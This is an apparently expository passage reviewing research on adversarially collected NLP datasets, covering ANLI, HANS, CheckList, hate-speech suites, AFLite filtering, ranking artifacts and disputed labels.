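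The experiment also differs from the theorem in testing single models, each trained on everything collected so far, rather than a vote among all the models. The theory assumes the learner has unlimited data from the start, so it leaves out the ordinary benefit of having more examples. Every round of the experiment added examples, which must explain part of the improvement in all three arms.

Error in the experiment was also far above the level at which the theorem is informative. The best RoBERTa model still failed on 15.6% of the test, and if its error on the training mixture was close to that, the three-round guarantee would have been vacuous. The researchers stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was levelling off, although the model was still nearly nine points below people. The levelling off could be an early sign of the predicted stall, or the model may have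 been too weak for the remaining items.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment used the same ten paragraphs for training and testing. By the end, a model had seen roughly 700 hypotheses about each paragraph. It could, for example, learn who Margaret Hastwell was and then reject the test item that calls her Michael Faraday's wife, without getting better at working out family relationships in other texts. Adversarial writers who wrote about less obvious details would cover more of the facts in each paragraph, and that alone could give their models a lead on the expert test.

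To check for wider benefits, the researchers tested the final models on HANS and on MultiNLI pairs from unfamiliar kinds of text. Models from all three arms scored about the same as the original model. The lack of progress on HANS is surprising because HANS targets the word-overlap rule, which no longer helped on the updated-model data. This is probably because the models had already learned the rule from SNLI and MultiNLI, and a few thousand examples about ten paragraphs were not enough to undo it.

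Wallace and his colleagues suggest that covering many more paragraphs could make models robust on NLI in general. At the same number of hypotheses per paragraph, 1,000 paragraphs would require 1.1 million hypotheses, nearly seven times the size of ANLI's training set. Fewer hypotheses might be enough if what a model learns from one paragraph transfers to others, but the results on HANS and MultiNLI show no evidence of that.

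### Later loops, with people and with models as writers

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to detect whether anyone is injured in a continuation of a story. They attacked it in three rounds, first with human writers, then with machine paraphrases of the writers' successful attacks, and finally with writers who used a tool that suggested word changes. The amount of training data stayed the same throughout.

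After all three rounds, the average time people needed to find a failure had risen from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary stories didn't suffer, as the classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. Writers still found failures in the final classifier, but these fooled the earlier classifiers nearly as often. Most were therefore old weaknesses that had survived every round, like type 1 in the constructed case, rather than new errors caused by the training.

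Changing how people write examples may uncover more of these weaknesses than repeating the same procedure. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) reports four rounds of data collection for detecting German hate speech. With the same amount of data, mixing rounds that used different collection strategies improved the classifier more consistently.

Researchers have also used large language models to write the questions. One model proposes questions, another tries to answer them, and both learn from the outcome. Rounds are much cheaper without human writers, but there may also be no human check on the answers. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which applies this method to answering questions with a search engine, most of the improvement came early. In a later iteration, the larger model's score fell from 0.372 to 0.360, and further iterations brought little or no improvement.

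Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, followed a similar system, R-Zero, for ten rounds of mathematics. R-Zero rewards its question writer most when about half of the solver's attempts agree on an answer. It then treats the most common answer as correct. The solver's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2% to 49.1% in the third round, then fell to 34.6% by the tenth.

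The peak in the third round is a coincidence, since Shirali and colleagues' three-round result assumes correct answers. Their analysis of random labels is more relevant. A stronger model judged 76.5% of R-Zero's questions valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero selected questions for training if the solver's answers were moderately inconsistent, and just 27.6% of those selected in the fifth round were valid. Faulty questions also produce inconsistent answers, so R-Zero favored them when it selected for difficulty. When Li and colleagues repaired the faulty questions in one training set and left the others unchanged, the solver's final score rose from 46.5% to 49.9%.

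The questions also became repetitive. The five most common kinds made up 17% of a training sample in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero penalises repetition by comparing wording, so the question writer could avoid the penalty by rephrasing the same problem.

Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, trains the solver to reject invalid questions and uses a copy of the original model to detect repeated problems. Its score peaked at 51.9% in the tenth round. Without the validity check, performance collapsed in the later rounds, and without the novelty check it declined less severely. R-Quest still needs a stronger model at the start to label the examples from which the solver learns to recognise invalid questions. In the twenty-round experiment, human verifiers did this job in every round.

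## Simple tests given to models trained on adversarial data

In the twenty-round experiment, models improved steadily on hypotheses about ten paragraphs but didn't improve on HANS, so progress on hard examples doesn't guarantee progress on simple ones. Other researchers have run simple tests on models trained on ANLI, on the questions from *Beat the AI* and on adversarial examples of hate speech. Some of these models improved a great deal, though often on only part of a test suite.

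### ANLI and the stress tests

Nie and colleagues tested two RoBERTa models on the NLI stress tests, the program-generated sets that each target one weakness. One model was trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and the converted fact-checking data, and the other on all of these plus ANLI. They also tested both models on SNLI-Hard, which contains the SNLI test items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Most of the stress tests come in two versions, and the table gives scores for the version based on the kinds of text in MultiNLI's training set.

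| Test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| Length | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Spelling errors | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| SNLI-Hard | 84.5% | 84.7% |

Adding ANLI to the training data halved the errors on numerical reasoning and cut errors on antonyms by almost a quarter. No other score changed by more than half a point.

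Nie and colleagues nevertheless describe ANLI as particularly useful for negation and word overlap too. Their table lists a much older model that scored about 50% on both tests, but RoBERTa easily beats that model even without ANLI training.

The negation test only adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, so it has little to do with understanding negation. The word-overlap test likewise adds "and true is true". RoBERTa gets about 91% of ordinary MultiNLI pairs right, so adding an irrelevant phrase lowers its accuracy by nearly 30 points. Training on ANLI's 163,000 examples did not reduce that loss. This isn't surprising, since someone writing a plausible statement about a Wikipedia passage has no reason to end it with a tautology.

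Nie and colleagues tuned their models on the development portion of each stress test. They probably used those examples only to choose settings, since training on them would probably have produced a much higher negation score, judging by Naik and colleagues' retraining experiment. They tuned both versions of RoBERTa this way, so the tuning doesn't explain the difference between them.

The improvement with numbers may reflect how often the writers used them. In ANLI's development sets, 30% of hypotheses contain a number in the first round, 27% in the second and 15% in the third, compared with 8–9% in MultiNLI. Negation is no more common in ANLI than in MultiNLI, at 6%, 10% and 14% across the three rounds against 16%.

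This fits the results but doesn't prove the explanation. The counts come from sets that contain only verified failures, while the target model answered most of ANLI's training examples correctly. A hypothesis can also mention a year without requiring any arithmetic. The results may also be due to the source texts rather than the adversarial method. Numbers appear in 72% of ANLI's first-round premises but only about 15% of MultiNLI's, partly because Wikipedia articles often open with dates. People writing about the same passages without testing a model might have produced just as many numerical examples, but nobody collected such a set for comparison.

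The learner matters too. BERT scored only 65.8% on numerical reasoning after training on the same data as the better version of RoBERTa.

### HANS and other inference tests

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, trained copies of RoBERTa on various NLI datasets and gave each copy the same tests. Besides HANS, three of these tests are useful here. The first is the expert-written diagnostic set that accompanies GLUE. The second, the Winograd set, tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to. The third, the BIG-Bench set, combines four smaller sets on topics such as word meanings and what follows from someone knowing or believing something.

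| Training data | Examples | HANS | GLUE diagnostics | Winograd | BIG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.1% | 68.5% | 56.1% | 64.7% |
| MultiNLI, partly replaced by ANLI | 393,000 | 79.9% | 67.8% | 60.5% | 72.3% |
| MultiNLI plus ANLI | 556,000 | 77.9% | 66.8% | 57.1% | 71.1% |
| ANLI alone | 163,000 | 80.6% | 65.7% | not reported | 77.1% |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3% | 72.7% | 67.3% | 85.2% |

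ANLI made little difference on HANS. Kiela and colleagues warn that scores on specialised test sets like this one can be unstable, so a change of one or two points means little. With ANLI, the diagnostic scores fell slightly in all three mixtures.

A better pre-trained model had already fixed much of the failure on HANS. Half of the HANS items are entailments, so a model that scores 78.1% overall must get at least 56% of the non-entailments right. BERT, trained on the same data, had gotten at best 16% of them right.

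The BIG-Bench gain looks real, at 6 to 12 points depending on the mixture, but it doesn't seem to require adversarial collection. Liu and colleagues also expanded MultiNLI with SNLI pairs that a program had rewritten, without anyone trying to fool a model, and this raised the BIG-Bench score to 72.4%.

WANLI, the researchers' own dataset, gave the best results on all four tests. To build it, they found MultiNLI pairs on which a RoBERTa model's predictions had fluctuated during training. They grouped each of these with four similar pairs and had GPT-3 write new pairs on the same pattern. One new pair has the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied." They kept the half of the new pairs on which the model's predictions had varied most, and workers then labelled them, revising fewer than 4%.

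A model's behaviour also influenced the choice of examples here, but the method favours examples the model is uncertain about over those it gets wrong, and no person writes examples to fool the model. Liu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the steps separately, so it is unclear which of them helps with HANS.

Keeping MultiNLI in the training data reduced the benefit. RoBERTa scored 89.3% on HANS when trained on WANLI alone, but 82.0% when Liu and colleagues added WANLI to MultiNLI. The difference was smaller for ANLI, with 80.6% alone and 77.9% when added. The scores probably fell because the word-overlap rule often gives the right answer on MultiNLI. After their own retraining experiment, McCoy and colleagues similarly suggested that developers use training data that doesn't support the shortcut.

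One reason to mix adversarial and standard data is that it protects scores on ordinary benchmarks, as RoBERTa's results on SQuAD and MultiNLI showed. But mixing may also preserve shortcuts that help models score well on those benchmarks.

### CheckList after training on adversarial questions

The evidence from reading comprehension is more detailed. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo and colleagues ran 24 CheckList tests on RoBERTa, first trained on SQuAD alone and then on SQuAD plus the 30,000 questions from *Beat the AI*. The table shows some of the failure rates, averaged over six training runs.

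| What the item requires | SQuAD | SQuAD plus adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding "not" in the question | 85.9% | 0.3% |
| Linking "before" and "after" to "first" and "last" | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Telling a job from a nationality | 68.8% | 37.5% |
| Telling size, shape, age and colour apart | 39.5% | 16.2% |
| Telling who did something to whom, two people | 40.1% | 29.9% |
| The same with three people | 96.2% | 96.9% |
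| Matching "his" or "her" to a person | 31.9% | 33.4% |
| Understanding "the former" and "the latter" | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| Average of all 24 tests | 34.3% | 22.4% |

Training on the adversarial questions nearly eliminated some of these failures. In one test, the model reads that Taylor became an artist before Christopher did and must answer who became an artist last. The model trained on SQuAD alone failed this test about two-thirds of the time, while the model also trained on the adversarial questions almost never failed it.

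Other failures that look just as simple didn't change. Given that Rebecca and Maria are friends and that the former is an educator, the model still couldn't identify the educator. Just over half of the improvement in the average comes from two of the 24 tests, the first two in the table.

The failure rates also varied widely between training runs. On the "before" and "after" items, the SQuAD model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 32 points, so some runs had evidently learned the skill much better than others. The added questions may have made this unreliable skill reliable instead of teaching it from scratch.

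A stronger pre-trained model, with no adversarial data, nearly eliminated two of the most striking failures in the original CheckList study. RoBERTa, trained on the same SQuAD questions as BERT, failed none of the items built like "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is." and only 2.9% of those that require matching "he" and "she" to a man and a woman.

We can't credit all the remaining gains to writing against a model either, because the second training set was a third larger than the first, and Bartolo and colleagues didn't test the effect of adding another 30,000 standard questions instead. A few thousand might have been enough to teach the meaning of "not" in a question if SQuAD contained too few examples of it.

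They also trained a version of the model that first learned from about 1.8 million machine-generated questions in the adversarial style. Its failure rate on "his" and "her" fell to 8.7%, so RoBERTa could learn that distinction. But its failure rate on "he" and "she" rose to 15.5%, from 0.4% with the human-written questions. It also failed every item with "the former" or "the latter".

### Hate speech: the largest improvement

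The best evidence that adversarial collection can fix simple failures comes from *Learning from the Worst*, a project on hate speech. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained people write 41,255 entries against RoBERTa models over four rounds, retraining the model after each round. The first model was trained on 11 existing datasets totaling about 469,000 entries.

They then tested the target models on HateCheck (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite modelled on CheckList that contains 3,728 short, clear statements. It has 29 tests, 18 of hateful statements and 11 of harmless ones that resemble them. The harmless statements show whether a model is reacting to single words. One of these tests consists of statements that nobody in a given group deserves to die. A BERT classifier trained on an earlier dataset classified only 12.8% of these correctly, and Perspective, a widely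 used commercial classifier from Google, classified 3.8% correctly.

Some figures in the table are estimates from the published scores and the numbers of items.

| Target model | Adversarial training data | Hateful items | Harmless items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | below 57% (estimate) | above 67% | 60% |
| Second | Round 1 | 91% | 67% | about 84% (estimate) |
| Fourth | Rounds 1–3 | 95% | 93% | 95% |

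Kiela and colleagues give the last score as 94%, which is closer to the weighted average of 95% and 93%. Either way, the fourth model scored far above Perspective's overall 77%. It was also harder to fool, with an error rate of 27.7% on new entries, compared with 54.7% for the first target, even though the writers had more experience by then.

HateCheck isn't fully independent of the training data, however. In the second round, Vidgen and colleagues gave the writers a list of 22 kinds of statement to try, called pivots, drawn from earlier research on where classifiers fail. Röttger and colleagues had chosen HateCheck's tests partly from similar research, along with interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. About seven of HateCheck's eleven harmless categories closely match a pivot, including swearing, insults aimed at objects and replies that condemn someone else's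 hate speech. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They found no exact copies of HateCheck items in their data, and only 21 matches after ignoring capitals and punctuation, far too few to account for the improvement.

In the first round, writers didn't have the list and relied on their own ideas and the model's responses. The second target model, which had learned only from that round's adversarial data, had already gained about 24 of the eventual 35 points, so the list can't have caused that part of the improvement.

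But the early gain was all on hateful items. On harmless ones, the second target did slightly worse than the first, probably in part because 65% of the first-round entries were hateful. The big improvement on harmless items, from 67% to 93%, came after the writers received the list. From the second round on, half of the entries were also edited copies with reversed labels, which the writers made without seeing the model's responses. Second-round data made up about 60% of the fourth target's training mixture, as estimated from the published figures, because Vidgen and colleagues counted each second-round example a hundred times.

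The second round's data was also more useful on its own. A model trained only on first-round entries scored 47.7 F1 on the third round's test, while one trained on slightly fewer second-round entries scored 77.4. The second-round data had an advantage because both it and the third-round test contained edited pairs, but the large gap still suggests that instructions and edited pairs contributed much of the benefit on harmless statements, and that trying to fool a model was not enough by itself.

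Part of the early gain may also come from a clearer definition of hate. The 11 original datasets mixed hate with other kinds of abuse, and different people had labelled them by different rules. Bertie Vidgen and Zeerak Waseem worked on both the new data and HateCheck, which define hate in similar terms. Trained writers using the same definition might have produced some of the same improvement without a target model.

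### A gap that four rounds left

Vidgen and colleagues caution that a high score on HateCheck shows that a model lacks particular weaknesses, but not necessarily that it is strong in general. For example, existing commercial and academic models did poorly on the 3,930 simple statements that Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) later wrote for *Hatemoji*. These statements test whether classifiers understand hate expressed partly through emoji, and they include harmless statements that use similar emoji.

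Three more rounds of adversarial data collection started from a model trained on all four earlier rounds. That model handled ordinary text well but had seen few emoji. Ten trained people wrote entries for three weeks, and each entry had to contain at least one emoji. Training on the resulting 5,912 entries, half of them edited copies with the opposite label, made the models substantially better at recognising emoji-based hate without making them worse on text.

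A small amount of data was enough once someone had identified the gap. The simple tests led to the instructions, which led to the data. Different people labelled the tests and wrote the training entries, but the researchers chose the subject of both, so we can infer little from the improvement about weaknesses they hadn't thought of.

### Offensive dialogue and descriptions of injury

Two other projects trained safety classifiers on adversarial data, but their results provide less evidence about failures on simple examples. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan and colleagues (2019) asked people to find offensive messages that a classifier would accept as safe, then retrained it on those messages. The messages contained less swearing than those in existing datasets and relied more on negation, figurative language and knowledge of the world. The retrained classifiers were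 harder to fool in further attacks.

This shows that the classifiers learned something from the examples they had misclassified. But resistance to new attacks only measures performance on difficult messages. A classifier that has learned to recognise offensive uses of negation might now flag a harmless sentence containing "not", for instance, and this measure wouldn't detect the error. The second hate-speech target model had developed a similar problem.

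Ziegler and colleagues' injury classifier also became harder to fool. But it had missed almost no injuries in ordinary stories before adversarial training, so testing it on those stories could hardly have shown an improvement. In a retrospective later in 2022, the researchers acknowledged that they had fallen well short of their goal. Adversarial training had neither lowered the failure rate on randomly sampled text nor eliminated egregious failures.

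### Why some failures survived

Kiela and colleagues expect that, given enough rounds, writers will exploit every bias a model has and so remove it. This requires writers to think of the right examples. Someone reading an encyclopedia article full of dates will naturally write numerical hypotheses, and the first hate-speech writers produced many kinds of hateful statement without instructions. But writers are unlikely to add "and false is not true" to a sentence, and they gave emoji serious attention only when the researchers required it.

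Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because a model may train on examples that contradict a shortcut and still use it. This probably happened in the twenty-round experiment, where the word-overlap rule no longer helped on the updated-model data but HANS scores stayed the same. Training on WANLI without MultiNLI also gave better HANS results, which suggests that the existing data left in the training set can matter as much as the data researchers add.

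Some of the surviving failures may instead reflect a lack of ability. BERT scored nearly perfectly on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added suitable examples to its training data, which rules out this explanation for the HANS templates, at least when the test uses the same templates as the training data. No comparable result exists for "the former" and "the latter", where neither human-written nor machine-generated questions helped. To find out, someone would have to train RoBERTa on part of that test and see whether it could answer the rest.

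Of these studies, only the twenty-round experiment gave a simple test to models trained on adversarial and standard data about the same texts, and it found no difference on HANS. The studies with large improvements also changed the source texts, the instructions or the amount of data. They show that people can fix many simple failures while writing against a model, but not that they need a model to fool.

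## What re-analysis of adversarial test sets found

Writers' habits, such as repeating a trick with dates or never thinking of emoji, affect the test set as well as the training data. The selection formula predicts that a test made of one model's failures will contain a distorted mix of reasoning types and will penalise that model and its close relatives. Researchers have looked for these effects by labelling ANLI's development items one at a time and by filtering ordinary test sets against 18 models.

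### Labelling 3,200 failures by hand

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, sorted all 3,200 items in ANLI's three development sets by the reasoning they require. One linguist with ten years' experience devised 40 labels and spent several hundred hours applying them. Every item is a verified failure of the model targeted in its round.

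The linguist applied a label only if that kind of reasoning helped decide the answer, so an irrelevant date doesn't make an item numerical. An item can have several labels. For example, one passage describes the industrialist Eduard Schulte as "one of the first to warn the Allies" of the Holocaust, while the hypothesis calls him the only person to do so. The linguist labelled this contradiction numerical, because it depends on "first", and tricky, because it depends on what the phrase implies.

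| What the item requires | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical: numbers, dates, ages, order | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic: word meaning, negation, comparison, "and" and "or" | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference: who or what a name or pronoun refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky: word order, implied meaning, wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Outside facts and judgements of plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

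Within the basic group, negation rose from 5.6% of items to 9.8% and then 15.8%.

A second linguist independently labelled 200 of the items. The two linguists agreed 85.9% of the time on whether an item was numerical, but only 60.8% of the time on whether it required outside facts or plausibility. Corrected for chance (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), these figures are 0.68 and 0.16, and the figure for negation is 0.73. Another expert would therefore mostly reproduce the labels behind the trends in numbers and negation, but the last row of the table depends heavily on one person's judgement.

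### A larger share of fewer failures

The table is not enough to conclude that successive target models got better at numbers and worse at basic inferences. Williams and colleagues suggest that the second target may have improved on numerical items because it had trained on first-round data, but the numerical share fell by only 2.3 percentage points between the first two rounds. With 1,000 items in each round, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

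As the selection formula implies, even a large change in a type's share of the failures would not be enough to calculate the target's error rate on that type. For numerical hypotheses, for example, the calculation would also require a count of those the target got right, and the linguist labelled only its failures.

Combining the shares with each round's verified error rate gives a rough estimate of how many failures of each type the writers found per 1,000 hypotheses:

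| Failures per 1,000 hypotheses | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 75 | 31 | 17 |
| Basic | 58 | 33 | 43 |
| Negation only | 10 | 8 | 14 |

Between the first and second rounds, failures on basic inferences fell from 58 to 33 per 1,000 hypotheses. Their share of all failures rose from 31% to 41% because other kinds of failures fell faster.

These estimates rely on the development items being typical of all verified failures. Even if they are, the estimates depend on how often writers attempted each type, so they are not error rates by type. The target model, its training data and the limit on tries also changed between the first two rounds.

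### New source texts in the third round

The premises also changed, because only the third round included sources other than Wikipedia. Across all three rounds, 39.7% of items about Wikipedia passages are numerical, compared with 17.2% for news, 10.5% for how-to articles and 3.5% for fiction.

If the six kinds of text in the third round contributed equally, the published percentages also imply that about 40% of that round's Wikipedia items are numerical and about 42% require basic inferences, compared with 38.5% and 41.2% in the second round. These estimates come from only about 200 items, so each could be off by about seven points. But they suggest that the apparent sharp drop in numerical reasoning in the third round, and the rise in basic inference, came mostly from the new texts.

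A model can also improve on one type of question while that type's share of failures barely changes. Training on ANLI halved RoBERTa's errors on the numerical stress test, but the numerical share of failures on Wikipedia passages stayed near 40% throughout.

### Scores for each type of reasoning

Williams and colleagues also compared how well models handle each type. They report the average probability that a model gives to the correct label, rather than accuracy. A model that gave the three labels equal probability would score 0.33. The table shows the scores for one RoBERTa model from the group used as the third-round target. That model was trained on the training examples from the first two rounds.

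| Type | Round 1 items | Round 2 items | Round 3 items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Basic | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Reference | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Tricky | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Outside facts and plausibility | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The rows for basic inferences and reference differ from the published summary, where the two appear to be swapped. The separate breakdown of basic inferences gives the figures that the summary lists under reference, and the overall averages fit the number of items of each type only when the two are switched back. Williams and colleagues name reference as the hardest type, but with the columns corrected, basic inferences have the lowest overall score for this model.

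The overall scores are misleading. Numerical items look easiest, at 0.52, because most of them come from the first two rounds, when writers were attacking other models. In the third round, numerical items score lowest of the five types. Weighting the rounds equally removes nearly all of the difference between types, which then score between 0.45 and 0.47.

A smaller RoBERTa model that never served as a target shows the opposite trend on numerical items, rising from 0.32 in the first round to 0.39 in the second and 0.41 in the third. The third-round items are therefore hardest for the model the writers were trying to fool, rather than harder for every model.

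The same problem affects the comparison of source texts. The third-round target scored 0.55 on Wikipedia items and between 0.22 and 0.26 on the other kinds of text. Williams and colleagues note that much of its training data came from Wikipedia. But writers composed about nine in ten of the Wikipedia items in earlier rounds, against other targets, and all the items on other texts to fool this group of models. The gap would probably be large even if the model were equally good at every kind of text.

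Some differences are more credible because they hold within each round. This RoBERTa model scored 0.75, 0.55 and 0.22 across the three rounds on items that involve dates, and 0.51, 0.36 and 0.11 on items that require counting things mentioned in the passage, such as a company's two founders. Only about 75 items require counting, but the model scored lower on them than on date items in every round. Negation's share of items nearly tripled, but it was not unusually hard for the model, which scored 0.67, 0.42 and 0.23 on those items, close to its scores for basic inferences in general.

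### Filtering ordinary tests against 18 models

ANLI has too few target models to show how much the choice of target matters. Phang and colleagues studied this with adversarial filtering, which is easy to repeat because it needs no writers. They used 18 pre-trained models, with between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, to filter four datasets: MultiNLI, SNLI and two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

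Their method is a version of AFLite, a filtering algorithm from 2020. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the chosen model on a small part of the training data, then use it to turn every other example into a list of numbers that summarises the example.
2. Train many simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from these numbers, each on a different random part of the remaining training examples.
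3. For every remaining example, calculate how often classifiers that did not train on it get it right.
4. Delete the examples that the classifiers get right more often than a set threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 with what is left, until a pass deletes too few examples to continue.

The original algorithm filtered a whole dataset before it was split into training and test sets. Phang and colleagues filtered the evaluation examples separately and never used them to train the simple classifiers. They then fine-tuned all 18 models in the normal way and tested each on every filtered set. In most cases, the first pass alone removed more than half the evaluation examples.

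Filtering made the tests much harder, especially when a strong model was used to filter. On the full MultiNLI evaluation set, 17 of the 18 models scored between 79% and 91%. After filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45% (chance is 33%). SNLI scores also fell to slightly above chance. On the two sets of common-sense questions, most models stayed far above chance, possibly because these questions were already harder and the simple classifiers could not pick out as many easy ones.

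The models that scored 45% on the filtered set got up to 91% of the full set right. Only the selection of examples changed, so the lower score is not enough to show that the models barely understand inference.

### Why the rankings changed

The models' ranking depended on which model had filtered the questions. On the common-sense questions, models that did well on the full test still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied. On MultiNLI and SNLI, the strongest filter models severely disrupted the ranking.

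Part of this could be noise. When all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places in the ranking. If a filter removed every question that any model could reliably answer, the models would be guessing on the rest and their ranking would be random.

But noise can't easily explain the results when the filtering model and the tested model shared the same pre-trained base. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank after a model with the same base had filtered the test. Almost all models lost several places, apart from the weakest, which had little or no room to fall, and none rose. Random changes would have raised some. The tested model was a separately fine-tuned copy of the base, so the penalty affects other models built on that base, not just the filtering model itself.

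In his 2022 talk, Bowman calls such patterns "ranking artifacts," meaning predictable changes in a benchmark's rankings that have nothing to do with the models' ability. For example, one family of models might seem to have overtaken another only because the test questions were selected to be hard for a model from the second family.

The weakest models also scored slightly higher on three of the four datasets when a stronger model did the filtering. They may rely on simple rules such as word overlap, so a weak filter leaves in the examples that break those rules. A stronger filter gets many of these right and deletes them, leaving fewer examples that the weak models would get wrong.

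Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several varied models at once, which may spread the penalty among them and make the rankings more stable. This would require considerably more resources, and the filter would still tend to keep examples whose correct answer people dispute, as it did with every model they tried.

### Examples on which people disagree

Five people labelled each evaluation example in SNLI and MultiNLI, and a label counts as correct if at least three chose it. Phang and colleagues used these votes to measure how much people agreed on the examples that remained after each model's filtering. Agreement on these examples was lower when the filtering model was stronger. The examples removed in the first pass had high agreement, whichever model did the filtering.

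An example with a three-to-two vote may be difficult enough that some people made mistakes, it may be ambiguous, or its official label may be wrong. The votes alone don't show which is true, but any of these makes accuracy hard to interpret. The official label matches only 60% of the votes on such an example. A model that gives the other two people's answer is marked wrong, just like a model that gives an answer nobody chose.

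As models improve, disputed labels may account for a growing share of their remaining errors. Shirali and colleagues predict something similar in their analysis of random labels, because even an excellent model can't consistently match labels assigned at random. Deleting the examples that the model gets right then leaves the disputed ones.

Phang and colleagues suggest keeping disputed examples, since people can have good reasons for different answers. They suggest collecting more votes on each one and testing how well models predict the split. A model would then get credit for predicting a divided vote on a debatable example, but its score would no longer be simple accuracy.

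In 2022, Phang and colleagues extended the study to a third method, in which a program alters the wording of existing examples until a model fails. According to their abstract, all three methods can produce harder tests but also unstable rankings. They advise researchers to "tread carefully" when using these methods to build tests.

### Weaker evidence from tests that people wrote

The results on filtered tests may not fully apply to adversarial collection, because filtering only selects from existing examples, while in adversarial collection people write new ones and others check the answers.

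Phang and colleagues examined this by testing their models on ANLI and on the three collections of questions from *Beat the AI*. They fine-tuned the models only on standard data, using SNLI and MultiNLI for ANLI and SQuAD for *Beat the AI*.

About half the models scored at chance on ANLI's first round, while the stronger ones did clearly better. On the second and third rounds, most scored at chance except for the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-large, the type of model that writers had tried to fool in those rounds, scored well below chance. On *Beat the AI*, scores were generally lower for questions written against stronger models, though nearly every model got more than 10% of the answers exactly right.

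As with filtering, human-written tests collected against stronger targets are harder for models in general, and especially for models of the target's own type. But only two of the 18 models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, had served as targets for human writers, and both are weaker than the models that distorted the filtered rankings most. Phang and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusion about how badly human-written tests distort rankings. Strong models other than the targets still tended to do better on these tests, so the tests retain some information about ability.

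Phang and colleagues measured agreement only on the filtered sets, so there is also less evidence about disputed labels in ANLI. The closest substitute is the linguist's judgement in Williams and colleagues' study. The linguist found more than one label reasonable for 2.8% of items in the first round, 4.0% in the second and 7.6% in the third. The share of items that depend on a matter of opinion, such as whether a film is funny, rose from 3.1% to 10.8%. The change of source texts may explain part of these increases, and the two linguists agreed only weakly about which items were ambiguous. The share of items whose official label the linguist considered wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%.

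Verification should make human-written tests less vulnerable than filtered ones, but it doesn't remove the bias. Bowman warns that the usual interfaces make it easy to accidentally skew subjective judgements against the target model. Suppose two labels are defensible for a hypothesis. If the model chooses the one the writer intended, the writer has to try again. If it chooses the other, the writer submits the item and may earn a bonus if enough verifiers agree with the writer. Debatable items can therefore accumulate against the model even if nobody deliberately writes a bad one.

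### Scoring the same model again

Retraining a model can show how much of a test's difficulty depends on one particular copy of it. For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each target model ten times, and the copies averaged between 10% and 20% exact match where the originals had scored zero.

Within each group of ten, the scores varied with a standard deviation of only about one percentage point, so the gain comes from how the questions were selected, not from a few lucky copies. The original model's score is artificially low because the writers kept only questions that it happened to get wrong, including some that it would have answered correctly after a slightly different training run. A new copy gets some of those questions right.

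The F1 scores, which give partial credit, confirm this. The original models scored only 5.3 to 5.9, above zero because a wrong answer can share words with the right one. The copies averaged 21.3 for BiDAF, 29.4 for BERT and 26.7 for RoBERTa. A new model that scored 25 on the questions written against RoBERTa would appear to have quadrupled the original's score, but it would score slightly below the average copy of RoBERTa.

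Researchers can correct for this by comparing new models with retrained copies of the original model instead of the original itself, as Bartolo and colleagues did in their later experiments. This removes the effect of errors specific to one copy, but not the disadvantage shared by all models of that type. Retrained copies of BERT and RoBERTa still got more than four-fifths of the questions wrong by exact match.

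Bartolo and colleagues also suggest using a group of models as the target, as ANLI did in its later rounds. But in Williams and colleagues' analysis, a single copy from the third-round group gave the correct label an average probability of only 0.20 to 0.25 on that round's items, depending on the type of reasoning. Copies of one architecture evidently share too many weaknesses to replace a varied group of targets.

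### AdvScore: checking difficulty against people

Adversarial test sets also go out of date. After training on SQuAD and all three adversarial collections, RoBERTa scored 74.1 F1 on the questions written against BiDAF, close to the human score of 78.5. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) proposed a metric called AdvScore to measure whether a dataset is still harder for models than for people.

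The metric uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers at the same time. In the version used here, the probability that someone answers a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d(s-b)}}$$

where $s$ is the person's or model's skill, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $d$ is its discrimination, meaning how strongly the result depends on skill. When skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If $d$ is near zero, it stays near 50% for everyone, which is a sign of a bad question. Sung and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of Georgia, where both Atlanta and Tbilisi are reasonable answers.

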